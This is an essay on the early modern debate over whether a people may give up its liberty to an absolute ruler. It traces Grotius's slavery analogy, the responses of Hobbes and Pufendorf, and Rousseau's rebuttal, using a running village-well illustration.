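# Rousseau's Rebuttal of Grotius on a People Giving Up Its Liberty to a Ruler

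## The dispute and its terms

From the early seventeenth century to the late eighteenth, European political writers argued over whether a whole people may give itself to a king for ever if one person may sell himself into slavery. Hugo Grotius, a Dutch lawyer, answered yes in 1625 and took the individual slave as his model for the people. Samuel Pufendorf, a German professor of law, defended a similar view in 1672. Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered no in 1755 and again in *The Social Contract* (1762), where he added that a people which makes such a promise stops being a people.

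### The three writers

Grotius (1583–1645) came from one of the ruling families of Delft and held high office in the Dutch Republic while still young. In 1618 he was on the losing side of a struggle between strict Calvinists and the party of religious toleration, and the victors sentenced him to life in prison. He escaped in 1621 and fled to Paris. There, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hugo Grotius* (2005), the French authorities granted him a pension, which they did not always pay, and he wrote *On the Law of War and Peace*. A Paris press published it in 1625. The passage on a people that gives itself to a king is in book I, chapter 3, section 8 (I.3.8), where Grotius discusses who may lawfully wage war. To answer that, he had to say who holds supreme power in a state.

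Grotius dedicated the book to Louis XIII of France. Rousseau wrote that Grotius, a refugee seeking the king's favor, robbed the peoples of their rights to please him. Tuck (2005), in *Grotius and the Laws of War II*, gives some reason to doubt that this fully explains Grotius's position. Grotius stayed attached all his life to the republican government of cities like Delft. He had also compared a person's liberty to an owner's control of his property as early as 1606, in a manuscript defending the Dutch East India Company, when he had no French pension. Even if Grotius did write to please the king, that would not show that his argument was wrong.

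Pufendorf (1632–1694) grew up in Saxony during the Thirty Years War, and his family experienced its terrors. He taught at Heidelberg and then at Lund in Sweden. His main work, *On the Law of Nature and of Nations*, appeared in 1672. A year later he published a short version, *On the Duty of Man and Citizen*, which universities taught from for a century. Rousseau's rebuttal fits him less neatly than it fits Grotius. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Freiherr von Pufendorf*, he held that a people may accept a ruler with or without conditions, and he preferred conditions.

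Eighteenth-century readers often read Grotius and Pufendorf in the French translations of Jean Barbeyrac, a scholar from a French Protestant refugee family. He translated Pufendorf in 1706 and Grotius in 1724, adding long notes to each. Tuck compares the two annotated translations to an encyclopedia of the period's moral and political thought. Rousseau knew Barbeyrac's translation of Grotius and attacked both Grotius and Barbeyrac.

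Rousseau (1712–1778) was the son of a Genevan watchmaker and remembered a copy of Grotius lying among the tools on his father's bench. He inherited his father's rank of citizen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*, only a small minority of Geneva's residents held this rank, which made them members of the city's nominally sovereign assembly. He lost the rank when he became a Catholic and recovered it in 1754. He published the *Discourse on Inequality* in 1755 and *The Social Contract* in 1762. Geneva condemned *The Social Contract* for its religious views, and he renounced his citizenship in 1763. His case against Grotius is mainly in Book I, chapters 4 and 5, and Book II, chapter 1, of *The Social Contract*.

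### Why defenders of absolute monarchy wanted consent

An absolute monarch, in this dispute, is one whom nobody in the state has a right to resist, punish or depose. Many people obeyed such kings in 1625, but the kings' defenders needed a reason why subjects ought to obey, including those who could disobey without being punished.

Superior force does not give a king the right to rule. If it did, rebels who grew stronger than the king would acquire that right, and he would have no complaint against them. Rousseau made this point, but royalists had as much reason to accept it as republicans, because a king most needs his subjects to owe him obedience when he is losing.

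The main alternative was divine right, the theory that God set kings over their peoples directly, whether or not the people agreed. G. D. H. Cole observed in the introduction to his translation of Rousseau that anyone who rejected this theory was likely to adopt some form of social contract. Pufendorf rejected it because he thought that sovereignty comes from God only indirectly, through the human beings who agree to set it up, and that God is the author of free republics as much as of kingdoms.

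Consent could support a king's authority where force could not, because a promise still holds when the person who made it changes his mind or the person who received it is weak. If a people really has given its authority away, its later complaint against the king is like that of a man who regrets selling his house. Until then, subjects had mostly been the ones to invoke an original agreement, to hold kings to its terms. A king cannot break an agreement that has no terms, which helped Grotius argue against people who would let subjects "restrain or punish their Kings, as often as they abuse their Power".

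Rousseau also thought that only agreement can make authority legitimate, so he and Grotius disagreed about what consent can make legitimate, not about whether authority rests on consent or force. Even conquest is treated in the dispute as a kind of consent, because in the theory Rousseau attributes to Grotius, the captive promises to serve the victor in exchange for his life.

### The terms

Alienation means giving or selling something so that it is no longer one's own and one cannot reclaim it at will. If a woman moving abroad sells her house, the buyer may repaint it, let it decay or lock her out, and she can get it back only by persuading him to sell it. Delegation means letting another person exercise a power that one keeps and can take back, as she would if she instead hired an agent to let the rooms, collect the rent and mend the roof.

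Whether a woman has hired an agent to manage her house or sold it depends on whether she may end the arrangement, not on how much the other person does. An agent who has made every decision about the house for thirty years is still an agent, and a buyer who never visits still owns it. This is easy to miss with kings, because a people that has delegated everything may look the same on an ordinary day as one that has alienated everything.

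Rousseau objected to alienation to a ruler, but not to alienation as such. In his own account of how a state begins, each member alienates himself and all his rights to the whole community.

Suppose some families live in one valley and draw water from the same well. As long as each fetches water when it likes and answers to nobody, they are a multitude, meaning a number of persons without any union, each acting for himself. If they agree to meet, decide matters together, and treat each decision as the decision of them all, they become a people, meaning a number of persons united so that they can decide and act as one body. Only after this agreement does it make sense to speak of what the village has decided, even if every family already wanted the same thing.

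A pact of association is the agreement by which separate persons become a people. Cole gives the best-known real case, the declaration of 1620 in which the settlers on the *Mayflower* undertook to "combine ourselves together into a civil body politic". A pact of submission is the agreement by which an existing people places itself under a ruler. The English parliament that met after the flight of James II meant this kind of pact when it accused him of breaking the original contract between king and people. Pufendorf used both pacts, one after the other. Rousseau accepted a pact of submission in passing in 1755, but by 1762 he denied that one could exist.

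The writers used the word "sovereign" differently. In general it means whoever holds the highest authority in a state, so for most of Grotius's readers the sovereign of France was Louis XIII. For Rousseau the sovereign is always the assembled people, in France as much as in Geneva, whatever the king calls himself. A king could at most belong to the government, by which Rousseau meant the officers who carry out the sovereign's laws and whom the sovereign can dismiss. In the village, the government is the keeper whom the families appoint to unlock the well in the morning and replace the rope. Rousseau called this kind of post "simply and solely a commission", and he said the same of hereditary kings.

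In a dry summer, the villagers meet to vote on a limit to how much water each household may draw from the well in August. The tanner needs a great deal of water for his trade and would like no limit. This is a particular will, the will of one person or group directed to its own good. But the tanner also drinks from the well, so he has the same reason as every other villager to want it not to run dry. The general will is the will of the people as a body, directed to its members' common good, which here is a well that lasts until the rains.

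According to Rousseau, when the tanner votes, the village is asking him whether the limit agrees with the general will, not exactly whether he likes it. He can answer the wrong question by voting for his interests as a tanner, and if most of the village tans hides for a living, the majority can do the same. The vote would then have a winner, but the villagers would not have found the general will. Even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that they have found it, since they might all be voting for their private advantage or out of fear. A group's will can also be general among its members but particular in a larger community, as the tanners' shared will is in the village.

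The last two terms come from a single chapter of *The Social Contract*. A promise simply to obey, meaning to obey without qualification, is a promise to do whatever the ruler commands, with no right to withdraw. If the villagers promise to keep to the hours the keeper sets this summer, they have agreed to obey him in one matter for a limited time. They promise simply to obey if they agree to do anything he orders from now on, with no say in when that ends.

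The silence clause refers to Rousseau's allowance, made immediately afterwards, that a ruler's commands may count as the general will while the people is free to oppose them and does not. Suppose the keeper moves the opening hour from six to seven and pins up a notice. The villagers could meet on Sunday and overrule him, but do not. Their silence counts as agreement unless he has locked the meeting house. Rousseau warned of the ruler who exploits "a silence he does not allow to be broken".

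### Possible, binding, wise

The claim that a people "cannot" give itself to a king may have several meanings, and much of the later argument depends on which one is intended.

Rousseau may mean that there is no such act as a people giving itself to a king, just as a man cannot sell his house to himself. The man can draw up a deed and sign it as both buyer and seller, but no sale has taken place. Whether a people can give itself away depends partly on whether a people exists to do the giving, and whether one still exists afterwards for the king to rule.

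He may instead accept that the act can take place but deny that it obliges anyone. A man who signs away his house at gunpoint has signed, but he does not owe the house. When a whole people acts, there is also the question of whom the act might bind: those who voted for the king, those who voted against him, or their children, who had no vote.

Rousseau may instead mean only that a people would be foolish to give up its liberty to a ruler. A man who sells his only house for the price of a good dinner is foolish, but the sale is real and the buyer may hold him to it.

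Writers who call such an agreement "impossible" do not always mean the first of these claims. Olsthoorn and van Apeldoorn report that for the English philosopher John Locke, an agreement to submit to absolute rule is "not just imprudent, but morally impossible". Locke's reason is that it would give the ruler a power over life that belongs to God. People could still draw up such an agreement and live under it for years, but it would be void, like the sale of a neighbour's house. Locke's point therefore concerns whether the agreement binds.

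Grotius made one of these distinctions himself. He wrote that the issue is what a people may lawfully do. He set aside the bad effects of absolute rule, because every form of government has some, and the question of what to presume when it is unclear what a people agreed to. A list of cruel kings therefore doesn't refute him, since it shows at most that a people was unwise to give up its liberty.

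Rousseau used the same distinction for the opposite purpose. He agreed that changing an established government is always dangerous and that a people should leave it alone until it becomes incompatible with the public good. But he called this caution "a maxim of policy and not a rule of right". Villagers who have every reason to keep a good well-keeper for life still have the right to dismiss him.

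## Grotius's case in 1625

Grotius called a power supreme when no other human will can void its acts. He thought such power had two holders. The state as a whole holds it, much as the whole body has sight, and a particular person or group within the state holds it as the eye does. Laws and customs determine whether the second holder is a king, a council of nobles or an assembly. His opponents thought the people keep supreme power in every country, whatever its laws and customs. He replies to them in Book I, chapter 3, section 8.

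### The argument

The English translation of 1738, reprinted as Grotius's *The Rights of War and Peace* (2005), gives the core of the reply in less than a page. It has five premises:

1. A person may lawfully make himself a slave to anyone he pleases, as Hebrew and Roman law both show.
2. A people that is at its own disposal may do likewise. It may hand itself over to one or more persons and give them the whole right of governing it.
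3. The question is what is lawful, not what to presume in a doubtful case.
4. Bad effects do not make such a transfer unlawful.
5. A people may choose any form of government, as a person may choose any way of living. The ruler's right therefore extends as far as the people willed when they conferred it, however good or bad the resulting constitution is.

Grotius concluded that supreme power does not always lie with the people. He argued that a people who choose to hand over all of it, "without reserving any Share of that Right to themselves", keep no right to punish their king.

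Grotius's case depends mainly on a comparison between a person and a people. He asked why a people should not be able to do lawfully what one man can, and left his opponents to find the difference. The comparison came easily to him because he thought of liberty as something a person has. In the first chapter of *On the Law of War and Peace*, he defines liberty as the power we have over ourselves and lists it among a person's rights, beside property and a master's power over his slaves. If a person has liberty as he has a field, it is natural to ask why he cannot part with it, and then why a people cannot part with its own.

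The two laws Grotius cited are narrower than his first premise, that anyone may enslave himself to whomever he pleases. The verse from Exodus concerns a Hebrew servant who is due to go free after six years but chooses to stay, so his master pierces his ear and keeps him for life. The passage from Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century Roman law textbook, concerns a free man over twenty who lets someone sell him as a slave so that he can share the price. Still, both laws describe a man who becomes a slave for life by his own choice, which is most of what Grotius needs to show.

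An abridged translation may make Grotius's argument seem milder than it is. In one such version, *The Division of War Into Public and Private*, the people transfer their rights "for the benefit of better government and more certain protection". Those words are missing from the full text, where the transfer is valid whether or not the people get anything in return.

### Why a people might do it

Grotius then gave reasons why a people might want to give up its power. It may be on the brink of destruction with no other way to save itself, or so short of food that it cannot otherwise survive. His example is the Campanians, the people around Capua in southern Italy, who asked Rome for help against the Samnites in 343 BC. When Rome would not help them as allies, they surrendered their city, fields and temples to the Roman Senate, so that Rome would be defending its own possessions. The Campanians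 gave themselves to another republic, not to a king, so Grotius asked what prevents a people from yielding itself to one powerful prince in the same way.

Grotius thought that some peoples are better at obeying than at ruling themselves. He borrowed Aristotle's view that certain men are slaves by nature and applied it to whole nations. When the Romans offered freedom to the Cappadocians, a people in what is now central Turkey, the Cappadocians answered that they could not live without a king. This case is weaker than that of the Campanians, because a people that asks for a king has shown that it prefers monarchy but may still expect to be able to remove a bad king.

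Grotius thought a people might also give up its liberty to copy nations that had lived happily for centuries under absolute kings, or because its own affairs were so ruined that only one man's rule could mend them. He wrote that many wise Romans thought their republic had reached that state in the time of Augustus.

Grotius also imagined a landowner who lets settlers onto his estate only if they accept him as ruler, and a master who frees his slaves on the same terms. Each person submits separately, as a member of a multitude, and if they ever become a people, they already have a ruler. Grotius used these cases to show that kings do not always get their power from a people. The cases do not support the claim that an existing people can give itself up, because no people does so in them.

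Grotius also listed many ancient towns that had belonged to other cities, such as those that Rhodes ruled on the mainland. He argued that their subjection would have been void if the right to govern always depended on the will of the governed. Even the most democratic republics shut out the very poor, foreigners, women and the young, who had to obey an assembly in which they had no voice. An opponent could accept that all this subjection was void, but the examples do show that the opponent's principle condemns much more than kings.

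Some of Grotius's evidence is poor. To show that the early kings of Argos were absolute, he quoted a play by Aeschylus in which a chorus tells the king that he is the city and the public. Barbeyrac, following John Milton, pointed out in his notes that the speakers are foreign women begging for protection, and that the king answers that he will do nothing without the people's consent.

### Answers to objectors

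Grotius's opponents argued that whoever sets up a power must be superior to it. Grotius replied that this is true only of a power whose effect always depends on the will of the person who set it up. He gave the example of a woman, who may choose her husband freely but, in Grotius's view, must always obey him afterward. He also cited the Roman Valentinian, whose soldiers had made him emperor and then asked him for something he did not like. Valentinian answered that it had been in their power to choose him, but that the decision was now his.

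The example of the wife refutes the general principle, if one grants what Grotius believed about marriage, but it does not show that a people's choice of king is the same kind of choice. A wife in 1625 could not take back her choice because church and state law bound her to it, and Grotius mentions in Book III that marriages could end under the old Roman law. Roman law, which he appealed to on slavery, would therefore have helped him less here. An objector can still ask what binds a people to its choice in the way Christian law bound a wife to hers.

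The next objection was that government exists for the sake of the governed, so the governed must be superior to their rulers. Grotius agreed that most governments exist directly for the good of their subjects, but not all. A master rules his slave for the master's own benefit, and a conqueror may rule a kingdom for the conqueror's benefit. Even when a government exists for its subjects' good, he argued, they are not necessarily superior to their ruler. A guardian looks after a child for the child's benefit but still has power over the child.

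Grotius answered the objection that a court can remove a bad guardian by saying that a guardian has someone above him and a sovereign does not. Appeals must stop somewhere, he argued, "either in one Person, or in an Assembly", and if the last judge does wrong, only God can punish him. He thought subjects should put up with a greedy prince as farmers put up with storms and barren years. His argument that appeals must stop somewhere is good, but it does not favor kings. An assembly of the whole people could be the last judge, as Grotius's own words allow, and the king would then have someone above him, as a guardian does.

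Some writers preferred a compromise, which Grotius called mutual subjection, in which the people must obey the king while he uses his power well and he becomes subject to them when he abuses it. If this meant only that nobody has to carry out a plainly unjust order, Grotius accepted it, but he denied that a right to refuse includes a right to compel or command the king. If it meant that king and people share power, he argued that their shares must be divided by something both sides can see, such as place, person or kind of business. They could not be divided by whether an act is good or bad, because that is usually what the two sides disagree about.

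Suppose the villagers let their keeper set the hours of the well as long as he sets them sensibly, and take the decision back whenever he doesn't. In a dry August, the keeper thinks his hours are sensible, the tanner thinks they are ruinous, and both the keeper and the village meeting claim the right to set them. Grotius was right that this arrangement needs a judge but doesn't provide one. But his objection applies only when power is divided, not when the villagers keep all of it and may dismiss the keeper for any reason or none.

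### Property, use and the Roman dictator

In section 11 Grotius distinguished what a ruler holds from how he holds it, a distinction he took from property law. One way to hold property is by usufruct, the right to use something that belongs to someone else and to keep what it yields. A widow with the usufruct of an orchard may eat or sell the apples for the rest of her life, but she may not sell the orchard.

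Grotius thought that most kings, elected or hereditary, hold sovereignty by usufruct, a right to use it without owning it. Inheritance doesn't change the extent of their power, because an heir receives only the right that the first king of the family had. He thought other kings own their sovereignty outright, such as those who won it in a just war and those to whom a people submitted unconditionally to avoid something worse. A king who owns his kingdom can give it away or leave it in his will, as Attalus of Pergamum left his to Rome. Grotius would not presume that a people who set up a king by full and free consent meant to let him do this.

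The French jurist François Hotman had objected that free men are not goods to be traded. Grotius replied by distinguishing personal liberty, which is freedom from a private master, from civil liberty, which is a people's freedom from a king. What passes to a new owner along with a kingdom "is not the Men themselves, but the perpetual Right of governing them". When Attalus died, a farmer in Pergamum got a new sovereign but did not become anybody's slave.

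This reply makes the doctrine less brutal than its opening comparison suggests, but it also weakens the comparison. A man who sells himself gives up his personal liberty, while a people that submits to a king gives up its civil liberty and its members keep their personal liberty. Grotius therefore needs both surrenders to be complete and irrevocable, even though they involve different kinds of liberty.

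Grotius's example of a sovereign for a limited time was the Roman dictator, whom the early republic put in sole charge for up to six months in an emergency. Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French theorist of sovereignty, had denied that a dictator was sovereign, because his power was not perpetual, and Pufendorf later sided with Bodin. Grotius thought we should judge a power by its effects. Nobody could annul a dictator's acts while he held office. When the dictator Papirius Cursor condemned his cavalry commander to death for fighting without orders, the Roman people had to beg for the commander's life.

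Grotius contrasted the Roman dictator, to whom the people had alienated their power for six months, with the kings of the Vandals in Africa and of the Goths in Spain, whose peoples could depose them at will. He held that those kings were not sovereign, however long they reigned, because their peoples had only delegated power to them.

### What softens the doctrine

The slavery in Grotius's first premise is a milder condition than the word suggests. In Book II, chapter 5, he defined perfect slavery as lifelong service in return for food and other necessities. Olsthoorn and van Apeldoorn explain in *'This Man is My Property'* (2022) that Grotius, like Locke, believed God owns human life. The master therefore gets only a right to the slave's service and may not destroy him as he might a chair. Locke called this condition "drudgery" and thought people could agree to it.

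Grotius gave the same definition in Book III, where he quoted the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who called a slave a perpetual hireling. He added that it is wrong to kill a slave who has done nothing to deserve it. He knew that masters often did so and went unpunished, but he distinguished what law leaves unpunished from what justice permits. He also noted that Hebrew law let a man who had sold himself out of poverty work off his ransom. If a people's submission follows this pattern, the king may not kill his subjects as he pleases, and he owes them something in return for their service. Grotius did not draw this conclusion in the passage on peoples, and Rousseau attacked a harsher kind of slavery than the one Grotius described.

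The next limit comes from Book I, chapter 4, where Grotius held that subjects generally may not fight their rulers. A subject may refuse to do what God forbids, but he must then flee or suffer rather than take up arms. Grotius made an exception for extreme and unavoidable danger. He argued that men chose to form states because separate families could not protect themselves. If asked whether they meant to impose on every citizen "the hard Necessity of dying, rather than to take up Arms", they would probably have said no, unless resistance would throw the state into great disorder or kill many innocent people. He would not condemn people in such danger who used the only remedy left while taking care of the public good, though even they must spare the sovereign's person.

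Grotius bases that exception on a presumption about what people intended. This does not contradict chapter 3, where he ruled out such reasoning on a different question, whether a people can give up everything. Here the question is what a particular people did give up, and a guess about its intentions is proper evidence for that. By his own method, one should read even a sweeping act of submission as leaving out the duty to die without resisting, unless there is some sign that the people meant to include it.

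He then listed seven cases in which subjects may resist a king, or need no longer treat him as one:

- The king depends on the people, as in Sparta, where they could even put him to death.
- He has abdicated or plainly abandoned the throne. Mere negligence does not count.
- He tries to hand the kingdom over to another power.
- He sets out like an enemy to destroy the whole people.
- He loses the kingdom, either by wronging the lord from whom he holds it or by breaking a condition on which he received it.
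- He has only part of the sovereign power and invades the part that belongs to the senate or people.
- The people reserved a right to resist him in certain cases when they gave him the crown.

Several of these exceptions would not help a people that had given itself up entirely, because they apply only to peoples that kept some power or right, such as the Spartans, a people that shares power with its king, or one that reserved a right to resist him. A people that had given up everything could still treat a king as a private man once he abdicated. It could also resist a king who set out to destroy it, since a person cannot intend both to govern a people and to wipe it out. Grotius doubted that a sane king of a single nation would try this, but he thought a king of several nations might destroy one to make room for settlers from another.

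The last limit is in Book III, chapter 8, on what a conqueror may acquire. In the Latin text, printed in *De iure belli ac pacis* (1939) under his Dutch name, de Groot, Grotius distinguishes civil rule from a master's rule. Civil rule is for the benefit of the ruled and belongs among free people, while a master's rule is chiefly for the benefit of the ruler. A king who pays for a war himself may bring a people under a master's rule, after which, Grotius wrote, it "will not be a state but a large household". The two kinds of rule can also be mixed, so that the conquered keep some personal liberty but may own no iron except farm tools, or must give up their language. English readers can easily miss the household comparison because the abridged translation, *On Empire Over the Conquered*, says only that the conquered people is no longer an independent state.

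Grotius was writing here about conquest, not about a people that gives itself up. But he had treated conquest and unconditional surrender alike when he explained how a king comes to own his sovereignty, so the distinction should presumably apply to both. If it does, the comparison with slavery creates a difficulty for him. A people that truly becomes its king's slave, ruled for his benefit, is no longer a state, and he is no longer its king in the ordinary sense. If it remains a state under civil rule, it has not done what the slave does. Grotius never quite settled this. In the 1738 translation of chapter 3, he counts a conqueror's rule for his own benefit among "Civil Governments", but in Book III he calls the same kind of rule a master's.

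## Hobbes and Pufendorf on a people that submits, 1642 to 1672

Grotius did not say clearly whether a people still exists after it has given itself to a king. If it does, the king could still owe it something. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why anyone should keep obeying him, since the party that promised obedience no longer exists.

In *De Cive* (*On the Citizen*, 1642), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a people ceases to exist when it makes a king. He concluded that the king owes it nothing, though its former members must still obey him. Pufendorf accepted much of Hobbes's reasoning but held that the people survives and that its ruler owes it protection.

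### Why Hobbes thought the people disappears

Hobbes wrote that a multitude cannot promise, make a contract or hold a right unless each member does so for himself. When a thousand people promise, they make a thousand promises. When people say a city has taken up arms, they can only mean the people carrying them. The thousand become one person when they contract with one another to treat the will of one man, or of the majority of a meeting, as the will of all. By "person" Hobbes meant roughly what lawyers call a corporation, which can own property, make promises and act.

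Hobbes pointed out that bees work for a common end without a government, because what is good for each bee is good for the hive. Human beings compete for honor, think themselves wiser than their rulers and talk one another into quarrels, so their agreement lasts only until their interests diverge. He concluded that they need a single will, which they get only if each promises the others not to resist it.

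Hobbes treated a meeting of people to found a state as a democracy, because by coming they had agreed to accept what the majority decided. It remained a democracy only while everybody knew the day and place of the next meeting. Hobbes wrote that once the majority votes to transfer the meeting's whole power to one man, "the People is no longer one Person, but a rude multitude", because it has given away the supreme command that alone made it one person.

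The king owes the people nothing for his crown, because the body that gave it to him no longer exists, and Hobbes thought that an obligation ends when the person to whom it is owed ceases to exist. The subjects are still bound because their obligations were never to the people. Each subject promised all the others to do whatever the meeting commanded, and its last command was to obey the king. Hobbes added that each subject also transferred to the king his own right to use his strength as he pleased. Even if all the subjects released one another from their promises, which Hobbes thought would never happen, they could not rightfully take it back.

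Hobbes seems to contradict this in a later chapter of *De Cive*, where he wrote that the people rules in every state, even a monarchy, and that "the King is the People". But he was using "the people" to mean whichever person's will counts as the will of all. That person was the meeting before the vote and the king after it. The state therefore remains one person throughout, while the subjects can no longer act as one apart from the king. For Hobbes it is nonsense to say that a city has rebelled against its king, because only a multitude can rebel.

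### Kings for a limited time

A vote for a king does not always end the people. Hobbes considered a people that makes a man king for a limited time, such as his own lifetime, and he thought everything depended on what it arranged about its next meeting:

- If it goes home without arranging to meet again, it has dissolved. The king has absolute power and may choose his successor.
- If it fixes a meeting for after his death, it keeps the supreme power and he has only the use of it. Hobbes compared such a people to a king who hands over his business while he sleeps and takes it back when he wakes.
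- If it fixes meetings during his term, he is only its chief officer, and it may dismiss him early.
- If it may meet only when he summons it, it has dissolved. He may have promised to summon it, but nobody remains to whom he made the promise.

Hobbes used the Roman dictator as his example of a chief officer rather than a sovereign. While Fabius Maximus was dictator, the Roman people gave his cavalry commander, Minucius, equal power, which they could not have done if Fabius had been sovereign. Grotius had counted a dictator as sovereign for his six months in office. Hobbes's test for telling alienation from delegation in such cases was better than Grotius's, because he asked whether the people could still meet without the ruler's permission.

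### The argument in *Leviathan*

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) left out the founding democracy. Separate men covenant with one another to accept as their representative whomever the majority chooses. No people exists before the king, so none can give itself to him. For Hobbes, a multitude becomes one person through "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented", just as a hospital can count as a person because an overseer acts for it. Each subject is also the author of what the representative does, meaning he must accept it as his own act.

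This gave Hobbes a new argument that a king cannot have bound himself to his subjects by contract. The king could not have contracted with the whole multitude as one party, since it was not yet one person. He might have contracted with each man separately, but Hobbes thought those contracts would become void once the king became sovereign. Any act a subject called a breach would be the subject's own act, and nobody can do himself an injustice. The king could still act wickedly, which Hobbes called "Iniquity".

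The argument that the king's debt to the people ends when the people dissolves as a body is weaker than it looks. When a trading company closes, its members or creditors can still collect what it was owed. Hobbes needed to explain why the former members of a people cannot likewise collect what its king owed. He could reply, as in *Leviathan*, that each subject is the author of everything the king does, but this works only if the subjects have authorized everything. Hobbes himself wrote that people who limit their representative are responsible only for the acts they commissioned. If a king went beyond his commission, his subjects could therefore complain of what he did, because those acts would not be their own.

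Hobbes also argued, much as Grotius had against mutual subjection, that no judge could settle whether a king had broken a contract with his subjects. The lack of a judge is a good reason for a people to hesitate before making such a contract, but it does not show that the king's promise fails to bind him, unless one also accepts Hobbes's view that covenants are only "words, and breath" without force to back them.

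### What Hobbes's subjects and kings still owe

Hobbes distinguished a man who says "I give you Right to Command what you will" from one who says "I will doe whatsoever you Command", and he thought that subjects say only the first. A subject may therefore refuse to kill himself, to kill the king or to execute his own father. The king loses nothing he needs, since he can usually find someone else to carry out the order, and he keeps the right to kill the man who refused. Hobbes called the subject's obedience "simple" because nobody could perform a greater. But because the subject never promises to do whatever the king commands, he does not make the promise simply to obey that Rousseau would later attack.

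Hobbes's king also has duties, though he does not owe them to his subjects by contract. A ruler's highest law is the safety of the people, by which Hobbes meant a pleasant life as well as survival. A ruler who neglects it breaks the law of nature and answers to God. Hobbes did not think a king could add to these duties by giving up part of his power. If a king promises something that would leave him unable to govern, the promise is void, because a man who keeps an office must mean to keep whatever it requires.

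### Pufendorf's two covenants and a decree

Pufendorf set out his theory most fully in Book VII of *On the Law of Nature and of Nations*, but he also gave its main steps in a short version for students. According to Hunter and Saunders, in *Pufendorf on the Duty of Man* (2003), a professor of geometry translated the short version into English, and it appeared in 1691 as *The Whole Duty of Man*.

Pufendorf, in Book II of *On the Duty of Man and Citizen*, began from much the same difficulty as Hobbes. People who unite for safety disagree about what to do, and they avoid doing their share of what they have agreed. Pufendorf thought that they could settle their disagreements only by submitting their wills to one man or council, and that they could deal with shirkers only by giving someone the power to punish. But he divided the founding of a state into three steps:

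1. In the first covenant, each person agrees with all the others to form a permanent community and to manage their safety by common counsel. Anyone who does not agree stays outside.
2. The community then passes a decree that fixes the form of government.
3. In the second covenant, those whom it has chosen to rule promise to look after the common security. The others promise to obey and put their strength at the rulers' disposal.

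In Pufendorf's account, people form a state in three steps. They make a pact of association, choose a constitution, and then make a pact of submission. The third step completes the state, which Pufendorf called a composite moral person, meaning a body of many people with a single will and its own rights.

In Pufendorf's account, the second covenant does not cancel the first. When an elected king dies, the state falls back into an imperfect form, in which only the first covenant holds the citizens together. He admitted that they need some help to keep the peace, which comes from their country's shared name, their feeling for it, and the property most of them have there. In Hobbes's theory, by contrast, subjects go back to the liberty of a multitude if their king dies without a successor and they have no meeting arranged.

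Poland, whose nobles elected its kings, gives Pufendorf some support. When John Casimir abdicated in 1668, nine months passed before the nobles chose his successor, and Poland remained a country in the meantime. Hobbes could have answered that the nobles had kept their right to meet, so supreme power had been theirs all along and Poland had never had a true monarch. The example does not settle the matter, but Pufendorf's description is closer to how people in such a country would have understood themselves.

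A follower of Hobbes might also ask how Pufendorf's community can pass its decree. If a majority vote binds everyone, the community already looks like a democracy with supreme power, and the second covenant only transfers that power to a king. Pufendorf could fairly reply that the community has agreed to decide things together but has not yet given anyone the power to punish, and he thought a state was incomplete without that power. On this account, the people are a rather weak body between the two covenants, but they can still choose a king and receive his promise.

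For Pufendorf, the king's promise can bind him because the people is there to receive it. If he lets bandits burn the villages on his border, he has broken his word to the villagers. Hobbes would say only that he had sinned. Still, Pufendorf gave the villagers no court to hear their complaint. He held that the state's rights belong to whoever has the highest authority in it, and that the other members cannot claim them even if they all act together.

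### Liberty and goods

If all people are free by nature, a ruler can get authority over them only from them. Pufendorf explained this by comparing liberty to property. He wrote that a contract can transfer the right to a thing we possess, and submission can likewise transfer "the Right to dispose of our Strength and our Liberty of acting". Ellerman (2005), in *Translatio versus Concessio*, thinks Rousseau may have had this sentence in mind when he attacked Pufendorf. Pufendorf added that a man who voluntarily makes himself another's servant really gives him the power of a master.

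The comparison concerns the right to direct a person, not his strength. Unlike a man who sells his horse and can go home without it, a man who conveys his liberty of acting still has his own arms and must move them himself, though someone else may now tell him how. Hobbes had made the same point in 1642, when he wrote that nobody can literally hand over his strength, and that submitting to a ruler therefore amounts to giving up the right to resist him.

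Even if liberty can be transferred as goods are, the transfer need not be complete. A man can give away a field outright or on condition that his brother may graze sheep there. Pufendorf's chapter on transferring property in *On the Law of Nature and of Nations* has separate sections on the need for both parties to consent and on the difference between absolute and conditional alienation. By the same reasoning, a people could attach conditions to its submission, and a king who accepted the crown would also accept those conditions.

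Pufendorf did not treat even a voluntary slave entirely as goods. The master owes him his keep, as Grotius also held, and should not demand more work than his strength allows. The master also may not sell him against his will, because the slave chose this particular master. Pufendorf applied a similar rule to kingdoms, agreeing with Grotius that a king chosen by the people may not give the kingdom away.

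Rousseau later denied that a person can give up liberty as he gives up goods. Pufendorf had already conceded part of this point in his rules about slaves, which let a slave keep a say in who commands him. A seller keeps no such say over goods he has sold.

### Limits on rulers, and resistance

Pufendorf defined supreme power much as Grotius had, and he also thought that no human being may call its holder to account. He held that a ruler is above the civil laws because he can change them, although he thought it proper for a ruler to keep the laws that also concern him. Pufendorf's absolute king governs by his own judgment of what each situation needs.

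A people can ask for more than this when it confers the crown. Pufendorf observed that some nations had bound their kings to fixed laws, because one man's judgment can err and great freedom easily turns his will toward the worse. For important matters that nobody could settle in advance, they had also required the king to get the consent of the people or of an assembly of its representatives. Hobbes had argued that whoever sets limits to a power must be superior to it. Pufendorf thought a king could accept limits and still be supreme, since the assembly could refuse its consent but not punish him.

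Pufendorf allowed subjects to do very little against a king who ignores his duties. He wrote that citizens should bear a ruler's severity as good children bear a parent's bad temper. Even if the ruler threatens them with the cruelest injuries, individuals should flee or suffer rather than draw the sword against "the father of his country". In the longer work he also allowed a people to defend itself against a ruler who attacked it as an enemy. That exception is close to one of Grotius's, and it would not help a people whose king was merely greedy or unjust.

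### The day after the vote

Suppose fifty-five households share the village well. They meet and vote, forty to fifteen, to make the miller their king. They set no term or conditions for his rule and no date for another meeting. Before they go home, the miller promises to keep the well clean.

According to Hobbes in *De Cive*, the village no longer exists on Monday as a body separate from the miller. The tanner and the cooper owe it to each other, and to the miller, to obey him. The fifteen households that voted against him must obey as well, because by coming to the meeting they agreed to accept its decision. The miller owes the villagers nothing under any contract. He made his promise about the well to a meeting that ended on Sunday. If he throws dead sheep into the well, he breaks the law of nature, but he does not break a promise to anyone in the village.

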